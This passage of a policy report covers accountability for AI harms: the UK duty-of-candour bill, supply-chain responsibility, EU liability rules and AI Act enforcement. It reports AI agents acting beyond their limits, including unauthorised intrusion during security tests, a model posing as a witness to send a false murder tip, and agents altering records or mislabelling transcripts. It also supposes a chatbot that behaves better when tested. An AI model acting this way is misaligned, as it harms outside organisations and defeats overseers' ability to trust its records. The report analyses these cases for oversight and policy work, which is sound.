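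This is evidence that follow-up is weak, but a low rate of implementation would not by itself prove that governments were evading responsibility. Some recommendations are mistaken, expensive or out of date by the time they appear. A government that openly refuses one and gives its reasons has at least explained its decision. Ignoring a recommendation without saying so is worse, because it leaves no decision to question. The Grenfell inquiry recommended a legal requirement for a public record of recommendations and the government's response to each, with reasons for any refusal. Ministers agreed in February 2025 to publish such a record for inquiries.

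The Australian government accepted all 56 of Holmes's numbered recommendations in full or in principle, including a legal duty on heads of departments to help the ombudsman. It rejected her closing suggestion, which it did not count as a recommendation, to end the blanket exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information law. Without that exemption, the missing legal warning might have come to light years earlier.

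### The duty of candour

Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill is meant to make officials more forthcoming. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the football stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the crowd. The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, according to Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*. A dispute about the intelligence services had delayed it until ministers agreed that the duty to be forthcoming would cover those services too, with a secure process for sensitive information. The bill was still in the House of Lords in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026).

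The bill would require public bodies and officials to tell an inquiry or a coroner if they have relevant information, without waiting for a request. Once the person leading the investigation directs them to help, they would also have to disclose evidence, point out what is especially significant and correct their errors. Anyone who deliberately obstructed an investigation by breaking the duty could face up to two years in prison. Recklessness would be enough for the offence if they failed to help after a direction.

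The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would create a separate offence for public authorities and officials who mislead the public. In February 2026, the Green peer Jenny Jones asked why the bill excluded members of both Houses of Parliament from this offence (*My QSD on Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, 2026).

An inquiry into the hospital chatbot could require each of the four regulators to provide a statement of its position as well as its documents. Comparing the statements could then show where each regulator had relied on another. This would make it harder for them to give separate accounts that are accurate but leave out the haemorrhage.

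But the duty applies only once an investigation exists, so it would not make an agency act sooner. It also does little to make agencies find out what they don't know. According to the Ministry of Justice notes, public bodies need not search speculatively for information that might be relevant. Officials who had genuinely forgotten a test report, as the building department apparently did before Grenfell, would probably commit no offence. An agency that never collected error rates for hospital chatbots would have none to disclose.

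The duty also would not initially have covered the most damaging conduct in a British version of Robodebt, because it would not apply to ombudsman investigations. Ministers could extend it by regulation, and Vaz reports in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* that the government plans to do so for key ombudsman investigations, serious healthcare incidents and some health and safety cases. The healthcare extension would matter to the man with the haemorrhage, because he survived and his injury would be unlikely to lead to a full public inquiry.

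Private companies can have the duty if they had health and safety responsibilities connected with an incident, or if they provided a service to a public authority that significantly affected the public. The notes give the example of a company whose faulty software causes an event like the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted its branch managers because of errors in its accounting system. But a service provider is covered only if it contracts directly with the authority. Rennard, in *Hillsborough Law Bill*, fears that leaving out subcontractors would undermine the principle. The firm that sold the chatbot to the hospital could have to volunteer what it knew, while the company that supplied that firm with the underlying model might not.

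## Why harm from an AI system is hard to trace to one party

The firm that sells the hospital's chatbot probably did not build the model it runs on. A model developer trains a general-purpose model and rents out access to it. An application builder turns the model into a medical chatbot by adding instructions and connecting it to other software. The hospital then puts the chatbot on a website, where the patient asks about his sore knee. The problem of many hands therefore arises among the companies as well as among the regulators.

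Many firms contribute to ordinary products too, but the product is usually still available to examine after an accident. If an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug, the hospital can lock the pump away until an engineer inspects it. It can't do this with a model that runs on another company's servers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh explained in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that each company in an algorithmic supply chain keeps control of the component it supplies as a service, and that providers regularly update their models. If a model recommends ibuprofen and the patient has a haemorrhage, the version that made the recommendation may no longer be running by the time an investigator asks about it.

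### Control and evidence along the supply chain

The table applies Cobbe and colleagues' analysis to the hospital case.

| Party | What it controls | Evidence it holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, testing and updates | Training records, test results, some records of use | Which patients rely on the model, and for what |
| Application builder | Choice of model, instructions, connected software | Its own tests and conversation logs | How the developer trained and tested the model |
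| Hospital | Whether to use the chatbot, for whom and with what checks | Medical records, complaints, staff reports | How either company built its part |
| Patient | What he asks and whether he follows the advice | His symptoms and any saved messages | Which companies are behind the chatbot |

The model developer has the most control over how the chatbot behaves. According to Cobbe and colleagues, large providers offer most customers a standard contract to take or leave. The contract lets the provider change or withdraw the service at will and disclaims legal responsibility for what happens when people use it. But providers do little to check who their customers are or what they intend to do. A developer may not know that its model is advising people on blood thinners, so it has no reason to test for that danger.

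The application builder knows that patients will ask about medicines, but its chatbot inherits the model's faults, and the builder usually can't inspect the training data. If an update makes the advice worse, the builder may notice only when the chatbot starts behaving oddly, and even then may struggle to work out which component caused the problem.

The hospital can require a pharmacist to check the chatbot's advice, or bar patients on warfarin from using it. The hospital also has the patient's records, so it is probably the first organisation able to connect the ibuprofen with the haemorrhage.

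Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each party can see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. A proper risk assessment has to consider how the developer built the model and how patients use it, but often no single party knows both.

Testing each component separately doesn't solve this. Suppose the developer finds that its model gives wrong drug advice 1% of the time when it has the patient's list of medicines. The builder's software fails to pass on the list in 5% of conversations, and without it the model gives wrong advice half the time. The overall error rate is (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 50%), or about 3.5%. The developer can't see this rate from its own test, and the builder sees only an occasional missing list. After the haemorrhage, the builder could reasonably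 blame the model for answering without asking what medicines the patient took, and the developer could reasonably blame the builder for losing the list.

Records may be missing too, because a company that doesn't know who might later demand an explanation doesn't know what information to keep. The companies involved can also vary from one question to the next. For example, a chatbot might consult an outside drug database only when someone mentions a medicine.

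Cobbe and colleagues do not conclude that everyone in the supply chain is equally responsible, since some suppliers largely determine the outcome while others make no meaningful difference to it. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has looked at who actually influenced the use of personal data, whatever the contract said. Courts could treat AI harms the same way, but the contract stands until someone brings a case or a regulator investigates. The researchers also suggest requiring providers to find out what their customers do with a model, though they expect this to reveal only one or two more links in the chain.

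### Errors can be measured, but aims may be hidden

If the chatbot is merely unreliable, the parties can measure the risk before launch and agree who will bear it. A chatbot with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of answering 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, so if it passes that test, the hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. The builder could guarantee this rate in its contract, and the hospital could promise that a pharmacist would check any advice about blood thinners. After an injury, an investigator could repeat the test and find out whether the pharmacist had checked the advice.

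All of this assumes the chatbot behaves in use as it did in the test. If training rewarded it for long conversations, it could answer all 300 questions correctly and still discourage worried patients from phoning a doctor. A more capable system might detect that it was being tested and behave better. The hospital can't bargain over an aim it doesn't know about, and the chatbot's attempts to prolong a conversation might look like friendliness in the hospital's logs. The developer has better evidence because it knows what the training rewarded and can compare the model's behaviour in many other settings.

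Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the real internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test. The search missed some transcripts, which staff noticed only while assembling material in August for METR, an independent evaluator. The missed transcripts contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as severe.

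No hospital, application builder or regulator could have done this search without Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to share them, which suggests that outside scrutiny helps even before the outsider reads anything.

The four cases are hard to classify because one could blame the faulty configuration, the models' behaviour, or both. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but said that the models had pursued only the exercises they were given and had sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic tested this further by editing one transcript to include stronger hints that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway, so the misleading instructions were not the whole explanation. An investigator needs both the transcript and the model to run an experiment like this, and a deployer typically has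 neither.

A misaligned system might also tamper with the evidence. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Investigators can normally trust an unreliable chatbot's log as a record of its mistakes, but for a misaligned system they would want a separate log that the system could not edit.

### A false tip about an unsolved murder

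On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the model posed as someone who knew about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

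This supply chain was very short because Anthropic was developer, deployer and user at once. It built the model, ran the test and kept the transcript. The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned about it 81 days after the model sent it, when Anthropic contacted them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of that contact as 7 October.

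The police had no reason to search their spam for a message from an AI company. Anthropic had the transcript but was looking for other incidents first. Its review began in July with cybersecurity tests in which the models should have had no internet access, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). It later added tests in which the models were meant to go online, and looked first for incidents as serious as the unauthorised access to outside systems, then for milder ones. This order was sensible, but nobody outside the company could look for the false tip in the meantime.

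Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, did not name the organisations affected. Anthropic said the organisations had asked not to be named and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police identified themselves in a press release the same day. Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified each government agency involved. It also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. As Rijo points out, the report does not give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often the models took unintended actions.

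The cause is also open to argument, though both the test design and the model's judgement seem to be at fault. Someone who tells an agent to invent and perform tasks on random websites should expect it to submit some forms. But a cautious person given the same instructions would probably have left a murder inquiry alone, and Anthropic treated this as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted.

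No public body clearly had the power to make Anthropic explain the tip. The police investigate crimes, but giving police a false report is an offence in Pennsylvania only if a person does it knowingly, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents about unfair or deceptive business practices, but the tip had no obvious effect on consumers. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires leading AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

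Rosenberg reports that the police got a meeting with Anthropic, but this depended on the company having told them. The case fails the naming test and probably the power test.

Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. Cross also reports that a new White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and said this was "not optional". The demand gives companies somewhere to report, but it is weaker than a statutory duty unless an existing law penalises companies for ignoring it.

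### Who discovers AI failures

Anthropic found the false tip itself, but outsiders discover most of the failures that become public. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They began with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with oversight of working systems. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed 456 of the incidents, or 95%, and internal monitoring revealed the other 24.

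The researchers also looked for evidence that organisations had met duties in the EU AI Act, European data protection law and a voluntary American framework. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of post-market monitoring (checking how a system performs after its release). A recall, suspension or removal followed in 57.5% of the incidents, but typically after the harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure.

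Failures that a company catches and fixes quietly rarely reach a public database, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of the share of AI failures that companies miss. Suppose companies catch 900 of every 1,000 failures and outsiders discover the other 100. If all 100 become public but only about five of the 900 do, outsiders will account for about 95% of the database even though companies caught 90% of the failures. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

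The 77.1% figure has a different weakness, which is that the researchers treated monitoring as absent when incident reports didn't mention it. They used software to search the reports for keywords and to check how each incident had come to light. A hospital that checked its chatbot every day could be counted as having no monitoring because a journalist hadn't mentioned the checks. Under data protection law, by contrast, the researchers classified 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence. The AI Act therefore looks worse partly because of how they labelled missing information. The figure also doesn't measure lawbreaking, since the Act's monitoring duties did not yet apply to these incidents.

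Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations discovered themselves as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They warn that the group is small and that these organisations may simply have been better run. A more basic problem is that the way an incident was discovered counted as evidence for monitoring, so an organisation that found its own failure was likely to get a good rating.

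The study also found 47 incidents that appeared to breach at least two of the three sets of rules. Mumtaz and colleagues take this as a sign that several sets of rules do not automatically create a safety net. But they measured what reports mentioned, not what regulators did, so their results can't show whether one AI statute works better than separate laws for each sector. The results do support giving regulators a way to hear from the public, because patients and journalists often notice harm that a company has missed or kept quiet about. Regulators would still need the power to get the company's records.

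### How liability law can stand in for a regulator

An injured person can go to court even when no regulator has a mandate. The court then acts as the accountability forum and can order compensation. However, ordinary negligence law is poorly suited to AI supply chains, because the claimant has to prove who was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a man suffers a haemorrhage, and the evidence shows that the developer, the builder or the hospital alone caused it, with each equally likely. A civil court usually requires a probability above one half, so he would lose all three claims because he can show only a one-in-three probability against each party.

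A presumption of causation makes the defendants prove that they did not cause the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired toward a third man, who was hit in the eye and couldn't prove whose shot it was. The state's supreme court held both hunters liable unless one could show that he was not responsible. AI companies can often prove this more easily than the hunters could, because they can keep logs, and a presumption gives them a reason to do so.

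Under strict liability, a claimant must show that a defective product caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. This is useful when an AI system is misaligned, because the developer may not have known what aim the system's training had produced.

Joint and several liability lets the claimant collect the full compensation from any one responsible party, which can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court awards €100,000 and finds the developer 50% responsible, the builder 30% and the hospital 20%, but the builder is bankrupt. The man would receive the full €100,000, whereas he would get only €70,000 if each party owed only its own share. The companies, which have the contracts and the logs, can argue about the shares after he has been paid.

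The EU's new Product Liability Directive uses all three rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data.

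The directive does not apply in England. If the hospital were in Lyon and the chatbot new, the man could claim against the application builder, and also against the model developer if a fault in the model had made the chatbot defective. If both were liable, he could collect the full amount from either.

He would first have to present enough evidence to make his claim plausible. The court could then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and would presume that the chatbot was defective if they refused. If the technology was so complex that he still faced excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to his injury, the court would presume what he couldn't prove, as long as he showed that it was likely. The companies could try to rebut either presumption.

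The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. But manufacturers can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has excluded this defence. A developer might try this argument about an AI system's aim that no known test could have revealed. Courts have not yet decided whether it would succeed.

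The directive mainly covers manufacturers and importers, so the man could not normally use it against the hospital for deploying the chatbot carelessly. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped with such a claim. He would still have had to prove that the hospital was at fault, for example by ignoring the instructions for use, and that the chatbot's advice had injured him. If it was reasonably likely that the hospital's fault had led to the bad advice, the court could then have presumed that it had. The proposal would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems.

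In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Claims against deployers therefore still depend mostly on each country's rules about fault.

Liability is a poorer substitute for a regulator when nobody is likely to sue or the company can't pay, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984. Both conditions can occur with AI. A small application builder might go bankrupt after one serious injury. The false tip in Philadelphia injured no one and damaged no property, so even under the EU directive no one could have brought a claim. Public authorities can sometimes sue instead, but only if the company has arguably broken a law.

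Contracts can also weaken liability's effect on companies' behaviour. Under the EU directive, a company can't use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person, but companies can still negotiate among themselves over who ultimately pays. Given the one-sided terms that Cobbe and colleagues describe, the application builder may have to pay for faults in a model it could not inspect. The developer would then have less reason to fix them. And if the companies settle the man's claim confidentially, other hospitals that use the same model may never hear about the haemorrhage.

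## How the EU AI Act divides enforcement

A regulator that learns about the haemorrhage can warn other hospitals even if the companies settle the man's claim in private. The EU AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents to an authority, but not always to the same one. The Act covers many sectors and has at least 29 enforcers: the European Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor and one or more authorities in each of the 27 member states.

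### Who supervises what

The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk AI. Some uses are high-risk because they can seriously affect people's lives, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as a medical device. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, ban practices such as social scoring, and require that chatbot users be told they are interacting with AI.

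The table follows the amended text of the Act as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Model or system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| Systems from the same company or group as the underlying model, with some exceptions | AI Office |
| AI in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
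| High-risk AI in regulated products | Usually the authority that already checks those products |
| High-risk AI that banks and other financial firms use in their services | Usually the financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI for policing, border control, courts and elections | The data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
| AI that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
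| Other high-risk AI, including most recruitment tools | A market surveillance authority that each country chooses |

"Market surveillance authority" is a role that different kinds of organisation can hold. A bank supervisor, for example, takes it on when it checks a bank's credit-scoring system. One country might therefore give nearly all the national work to a single body, while another divides it among ten.

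Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights cannot enforce the AI Act, but they can obtain a company's documents through the market surveillance authority and ask that authority to test a high-risk system. Data protection authorities keep their powers under data protection law, even over systems that another authority supervises under the Act.

### Two routes for reporting serious incidents

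Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The provider must do so as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries.

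The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. This rule is useful for software that companies update often. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities "as appropriate". The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice suggests two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

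The man with the haemorrhage could fall outside both reporting routes, even if his hospital were in Lyon. If the chatbot were a medical device, its maker would report the injury under medical device law, because Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for such devices. If it were not a device, it probably would not be high-risk, and Article 73 would not apply. The model developer might have to report under Article 55, but only if the model had systemic risk and someone had told the developer about the injury. The Act therefore leaves much the same gap as the British system when a chatbot is not a medical device.

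### A recruitment tool that discriminates in two countries

Suppose that in 2028, when the rules for recruitment tools will be in force, a company in Dublin starts selling software that ranks job applications. The software runs on another company's general-purpose model. Employers in Copenhagen and Lyon use the software, which gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.

No applicant could discover this from her own rejection. The employer would have to tell her that it used the tool and, if she asked, explain the tool's role in the decision, but it would not have to tell her how the tool scored anyone else. The employer might not notice the problem either. If the tool recommended 12% of men and 8% of women for interview, an employer with 100 applicants of each sex would see about 12 men and eight women recommended, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 applicants of each sex,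 a difference as large as 120 to 80 would occur by chance less than once in 300. Somebody would probably have to combine several employers' records to find the problem.

| Step | Authority | Deadline | Where the case can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer notices the pattern and tells the provider, then the authorities | Danish or French market surveillance authority | Immediately | Each employer has too few applicants |
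| The provider reports the incident | Both market surveillance authorities | Probably two days | The provider denies that it has broken the law |
| The authorities respond | Both market surveillance authorities | Seven days | Each waits for the other |
| An equality body asks for documents or a test | Equality body, through the market surveillance authority | No fixed period | The request depends on another authority's staff |
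| A national authority asks for information about the model | AI Office | 30 days | The national authority must first try everything else |
| A national authority evaluates the tool and orders a correction | Danish or French market surveillance authority | None for the evaluation, then at most 15 working days for the correction | The evaluation drags on |
| A national ban takes effect across the EU | Other national authorities and the Commission | Three months to object, six months for the Commission to decide | Another country objects |

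The two-day deadline applies because the tool harms people in at least two countries other than the provider's own. If the provider were based in Copenhagen, only the applicants in Lyon would count, and the provider would probably have 15 days. Either deadline starts only when the provider or an employer becomes aware of the incident, so a company could say for months that it had seen an odd pattern but not a breach of discrimination law.

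The biggest omission is that the Act sets no time limit for the evaluation, which decides whether the tool broke the rules. The other steps could take nearly eight months: two days for the report, 30 days for information about the model, three weeks for the correction and six months for a disputed ban. A country can restrict the tool on its own market before the Commission decides, so women in Copenhagen might be protected while women in Lyon are not.

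Authorities would also have to find out where the bias came from. If it came from the underlying model, correcting one recruitment tool would not fix the others built on that model. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But for less powerful models, the Act mainly requires documentation and compliance with copyright law. A developer that met those requirements could supply a biased model without breaking the Act's rules for models.

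If the model developer bought the Dublin company, the AI Office would become the provider's only supervisor under the Act, even if the software stayed the same. The provider would report the incident to the AI Office, which would have to forward the information to the authority in Ireland, the provider's home country. The Act does not require the AI Office to send a copy to Denmark or France, where the applicants live.

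If the Danish authority suspected wrongdoing, it could ask the AI Office to act, but might wait up to four months for an answer. The Danish authority would still supervise the employer in Copenhagen, because the AI Office's exclusive power does not extend to outside customers. The equality bodies and data protection authorities would also keep their roles. Authorities in Brussels, Dublin, Copenhagen and Lyon could therefore each be handling part of the case at the same time, with none responsible for the whole.

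### What the AI Omnibus moved and postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, gives the AI Office its exclusive power. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before many of the Act's main rules were due to apply.

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had built the system and its model. The AI Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same group and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, finance and the courts, even when one company built both the system and the model.

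Under the AI Omnibus, most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add matching safety requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The preamble calls this a move to "a sectoral approach". The Commission must also identify where other product laws protect people equally well, so the AI Act's duties can be limited there. The EU therefore combined two approaches, giving one central body more control over large AI companies while returning some industrial AI to specialist rules.

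The AI Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk AI. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they gave companies more time to comply mainly because technical standards were late and governments had not set up the national authorities on time.

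The AI Omnibus delayed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not the reporting rules in Article 73. Until December 2027, a recruitment company could therefore argue that it has no duty to report because its tool is not yet legally high-risk.

If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if it later changes the design significantly. It can keep selling new copies of the unchanged tool. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but tools intended for private employers have no such final date. A company might therefore rush to launch before December 2027 and then avoid improving the design.

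Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only bought time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A rejected applicant might think the amendments went too far, since the tool that ranked her may never have to meet the new requirements. Both can reasonably object to the delay, which leaves applicants unprotected for now without reducing what companies must do later.

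### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes, have a model withdrawn and impose fines. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said this made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator".

Five days before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. The whole AI Office is larger and can also appoint outside experts. But the unit is small for a job that includes judging the claims of companies with billions to spend, and the AI Omnibus had just given the office more systems to supervise. The amending law directs the Commission to provide enough permanent specialist staff but leaves funding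 to the normal budget process. The American offshore drilling regulator shows what can happen when a regulator's funding does not grow with its industry.

The AI Office can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so a developer with €10 billion in annual sales could face a fine of €300 million. The threat of a fine is a strong incentive to comply only if the developer expects the office to find and prove a breach. If it thought the chance of that was one in 100, the expected fine would be €3 million, which might be less than the cost of complying.

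National enforcement started more slowly. Governments had until August 2025 to name their authorities and a single contact point. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites the European Parliament's research service. The other 19 may have chosen authorities without notifying the Commission of a contact point, but a national authority needs a contact point to send the AI Office a formal request for action.

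Denmark had not settled who would enforce the Act's transparency rules when they took effect in August 2026. According to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), the bill to set up Danish supervision had lapsed because of the March election. The ministry planned to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said someone who discovered an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. An industry association also objected, because companies had to obey the rules immediately but there was no authority they could ask for guidance.

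高 describes three channels that the Commission has opened for raising concerns. They serve members of the public with complaints about AI under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, companies that build on other firms' models, and whistleblowers. Mumtaz and colleagues found that outsiders revealed most publicly known AI failures, which suggests that these channels could be useful. But a woman with a complaint about the Dublin company's tool would need to know who made the underlying model before she could choose the right authority, because the AI Office would be the right one only if the same group had made both the tool and the model.

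### South Korea's lead ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is also an omnibus law, but it puts one ministry in charge. The Ministry of Science and ICT decides disputed questions about which systems count as "high-impact", a category that includes hiring. It can also investigate companies and order them to stop breaking the rules. For a Korean job applicant, the same ministry would take the lead whether or not one company had built both the recruitment tool and its model.

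In Korea, the Personal Information Protection Commission still enforces data protection law, and the National Human Rights Commission still hears discrimination complaints. The applicant might therefore deal with three bodies, but it would be clear which one was responsible for the AI Basic Act.

The ministry's powers are much weaker than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines after the law took effect. The European maximum for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. Schwab and colleagues also found that the reporting channel was missing, so the lead ministry might not hear about the recruitment tool.

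The Korean ministry must also promote the AI industry, and much of the AI Basic Act concerns that goal, so the ministry has the same kind of conflict as the American offshore drilling agency. The AI Office has some of this problem too, since the Commission also wants Europeans to adopt more AI. But the EU's national authorities must at least exercise their powers independently and impartially.

### The case for many enforcers

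The EU's arrangement has two advantages. A company has the same basic duties in all 27 countries, and each authority can use the expertise it already has. A bank supervisor knows how lending works, and a medical device authority knows how to investigate a faulty device. A new AI regulator would have to hire people with this knowledge or ask the older agencies for help.

The AI Act also lets authorities in any EU country evaluate a tool whose provider is based in another. Denmark or France can evaluate the Dublin company's tool without waiting for Ireland. If one of them bans the tool and nobody objects within three months, the other countries must restrict it too. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the authority where a company has its main European base usually leads cross-border cases, and critics have long blamed Ireland's authority for delays.

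If one country's regulator refuses to act, another can investigate. But this creates a volunteer's dilemma, because one authority pays for an investigation that benefits all 27 countries, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. The Act allows authorities to run joint investigations of serious risks in two or more countries, with support from the AI Office, but does not require anyone to start one.

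The European Artificial Intelligence Board is a coordinating body that is supposed to encourage consistency. It has one representative from each country, and its standing group gives market surveillance authorities a place to exchange information. The AI Office attends board meetings without a vote and runs the secretariat. The board can share expertise, issue opinions and support joint work, but it lacks a lead agency's power to order a national authority, such as Denmark's, to take a case.

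Without such a power, countries may differ in how strictly they apply the same rules, as American state and federal bank examiners did. In the EU, however, another country's authority can act when the first is too lenient, a safeguard the American arrangement lacked. It will work only if that authority knows about the problem and has the staff to act.

The AI Omnibus also changed how equality bodies get documents about high-risk systems. Under the original Act, they could obtain these directly from companies. They must now request them through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Companies will receive fewer duplicate requests, but a busy authority could delay a discrimination inquiry. Equality bodies can still approach companies directly if another law gives them that power.

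### How the Act does on the four tests

The Act only partly passes the naming test. It specifies a type of supervisor for almost every high-risk system, and governments must publish their authorities' contact details. But the right authority for the recruitment tool depends on who owns the model developer, which an applicant is unlikely to know. In August 2026, the Danish government had not chosen a supervisor for the transparency rules, so no one could have named one. A single complaints address in each country would help, if whoever received a complaint had to forward it to the right authority and tell the applicant where it went.

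The Act lets national authorities obtain training data and, in some circumstances, source code, and order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Many authorities will need more staff before they can use these powers well. The Act's main duties for recruitment tools do not apply until December 2027, but equality and data protection bodies can act earlier under the laws they already enforce.

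There is too little experience to judge how quickly enforcement under the Act works. The Act sets clear deadlines for reporting and for several responses, which is better than most of the reporting rules that Schwab and colleagues studied, but it sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic offer some early evidence about enforcement for models. There is no comparable record for high-risk AI systems because the main duties for them have not yet started.

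The consequences test is hardest for the Act to pass when an authority is at fault. A company that ignores the rules can receive a large fine. If the AI Office declines a national authority's request, it must give its reasons within four months, but only to that country's contact point. The Act gives an applicant no right to a decision on her complaint by a fixed date. Governments must report every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. The Commission can take a government that breaks EU law to the Court of Justice, but this is slow, and the women in Copenhagen would not learn from a judgment against Denmark why nobody had investigated the tool.

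## How the United Kingdom and the United States divide AI oversight by sector

Unlike Denmark, Britain and the United States have no single statute that specifies what kind of authority supervises a recruitment tool. Both rely mainly on agencies that already oversee particular industries or enforce general laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. British regulators mostly answer to one Parliament, whereas American states make and enforce their own laws alongside the federal agencies.

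### British regulators and the AI principles

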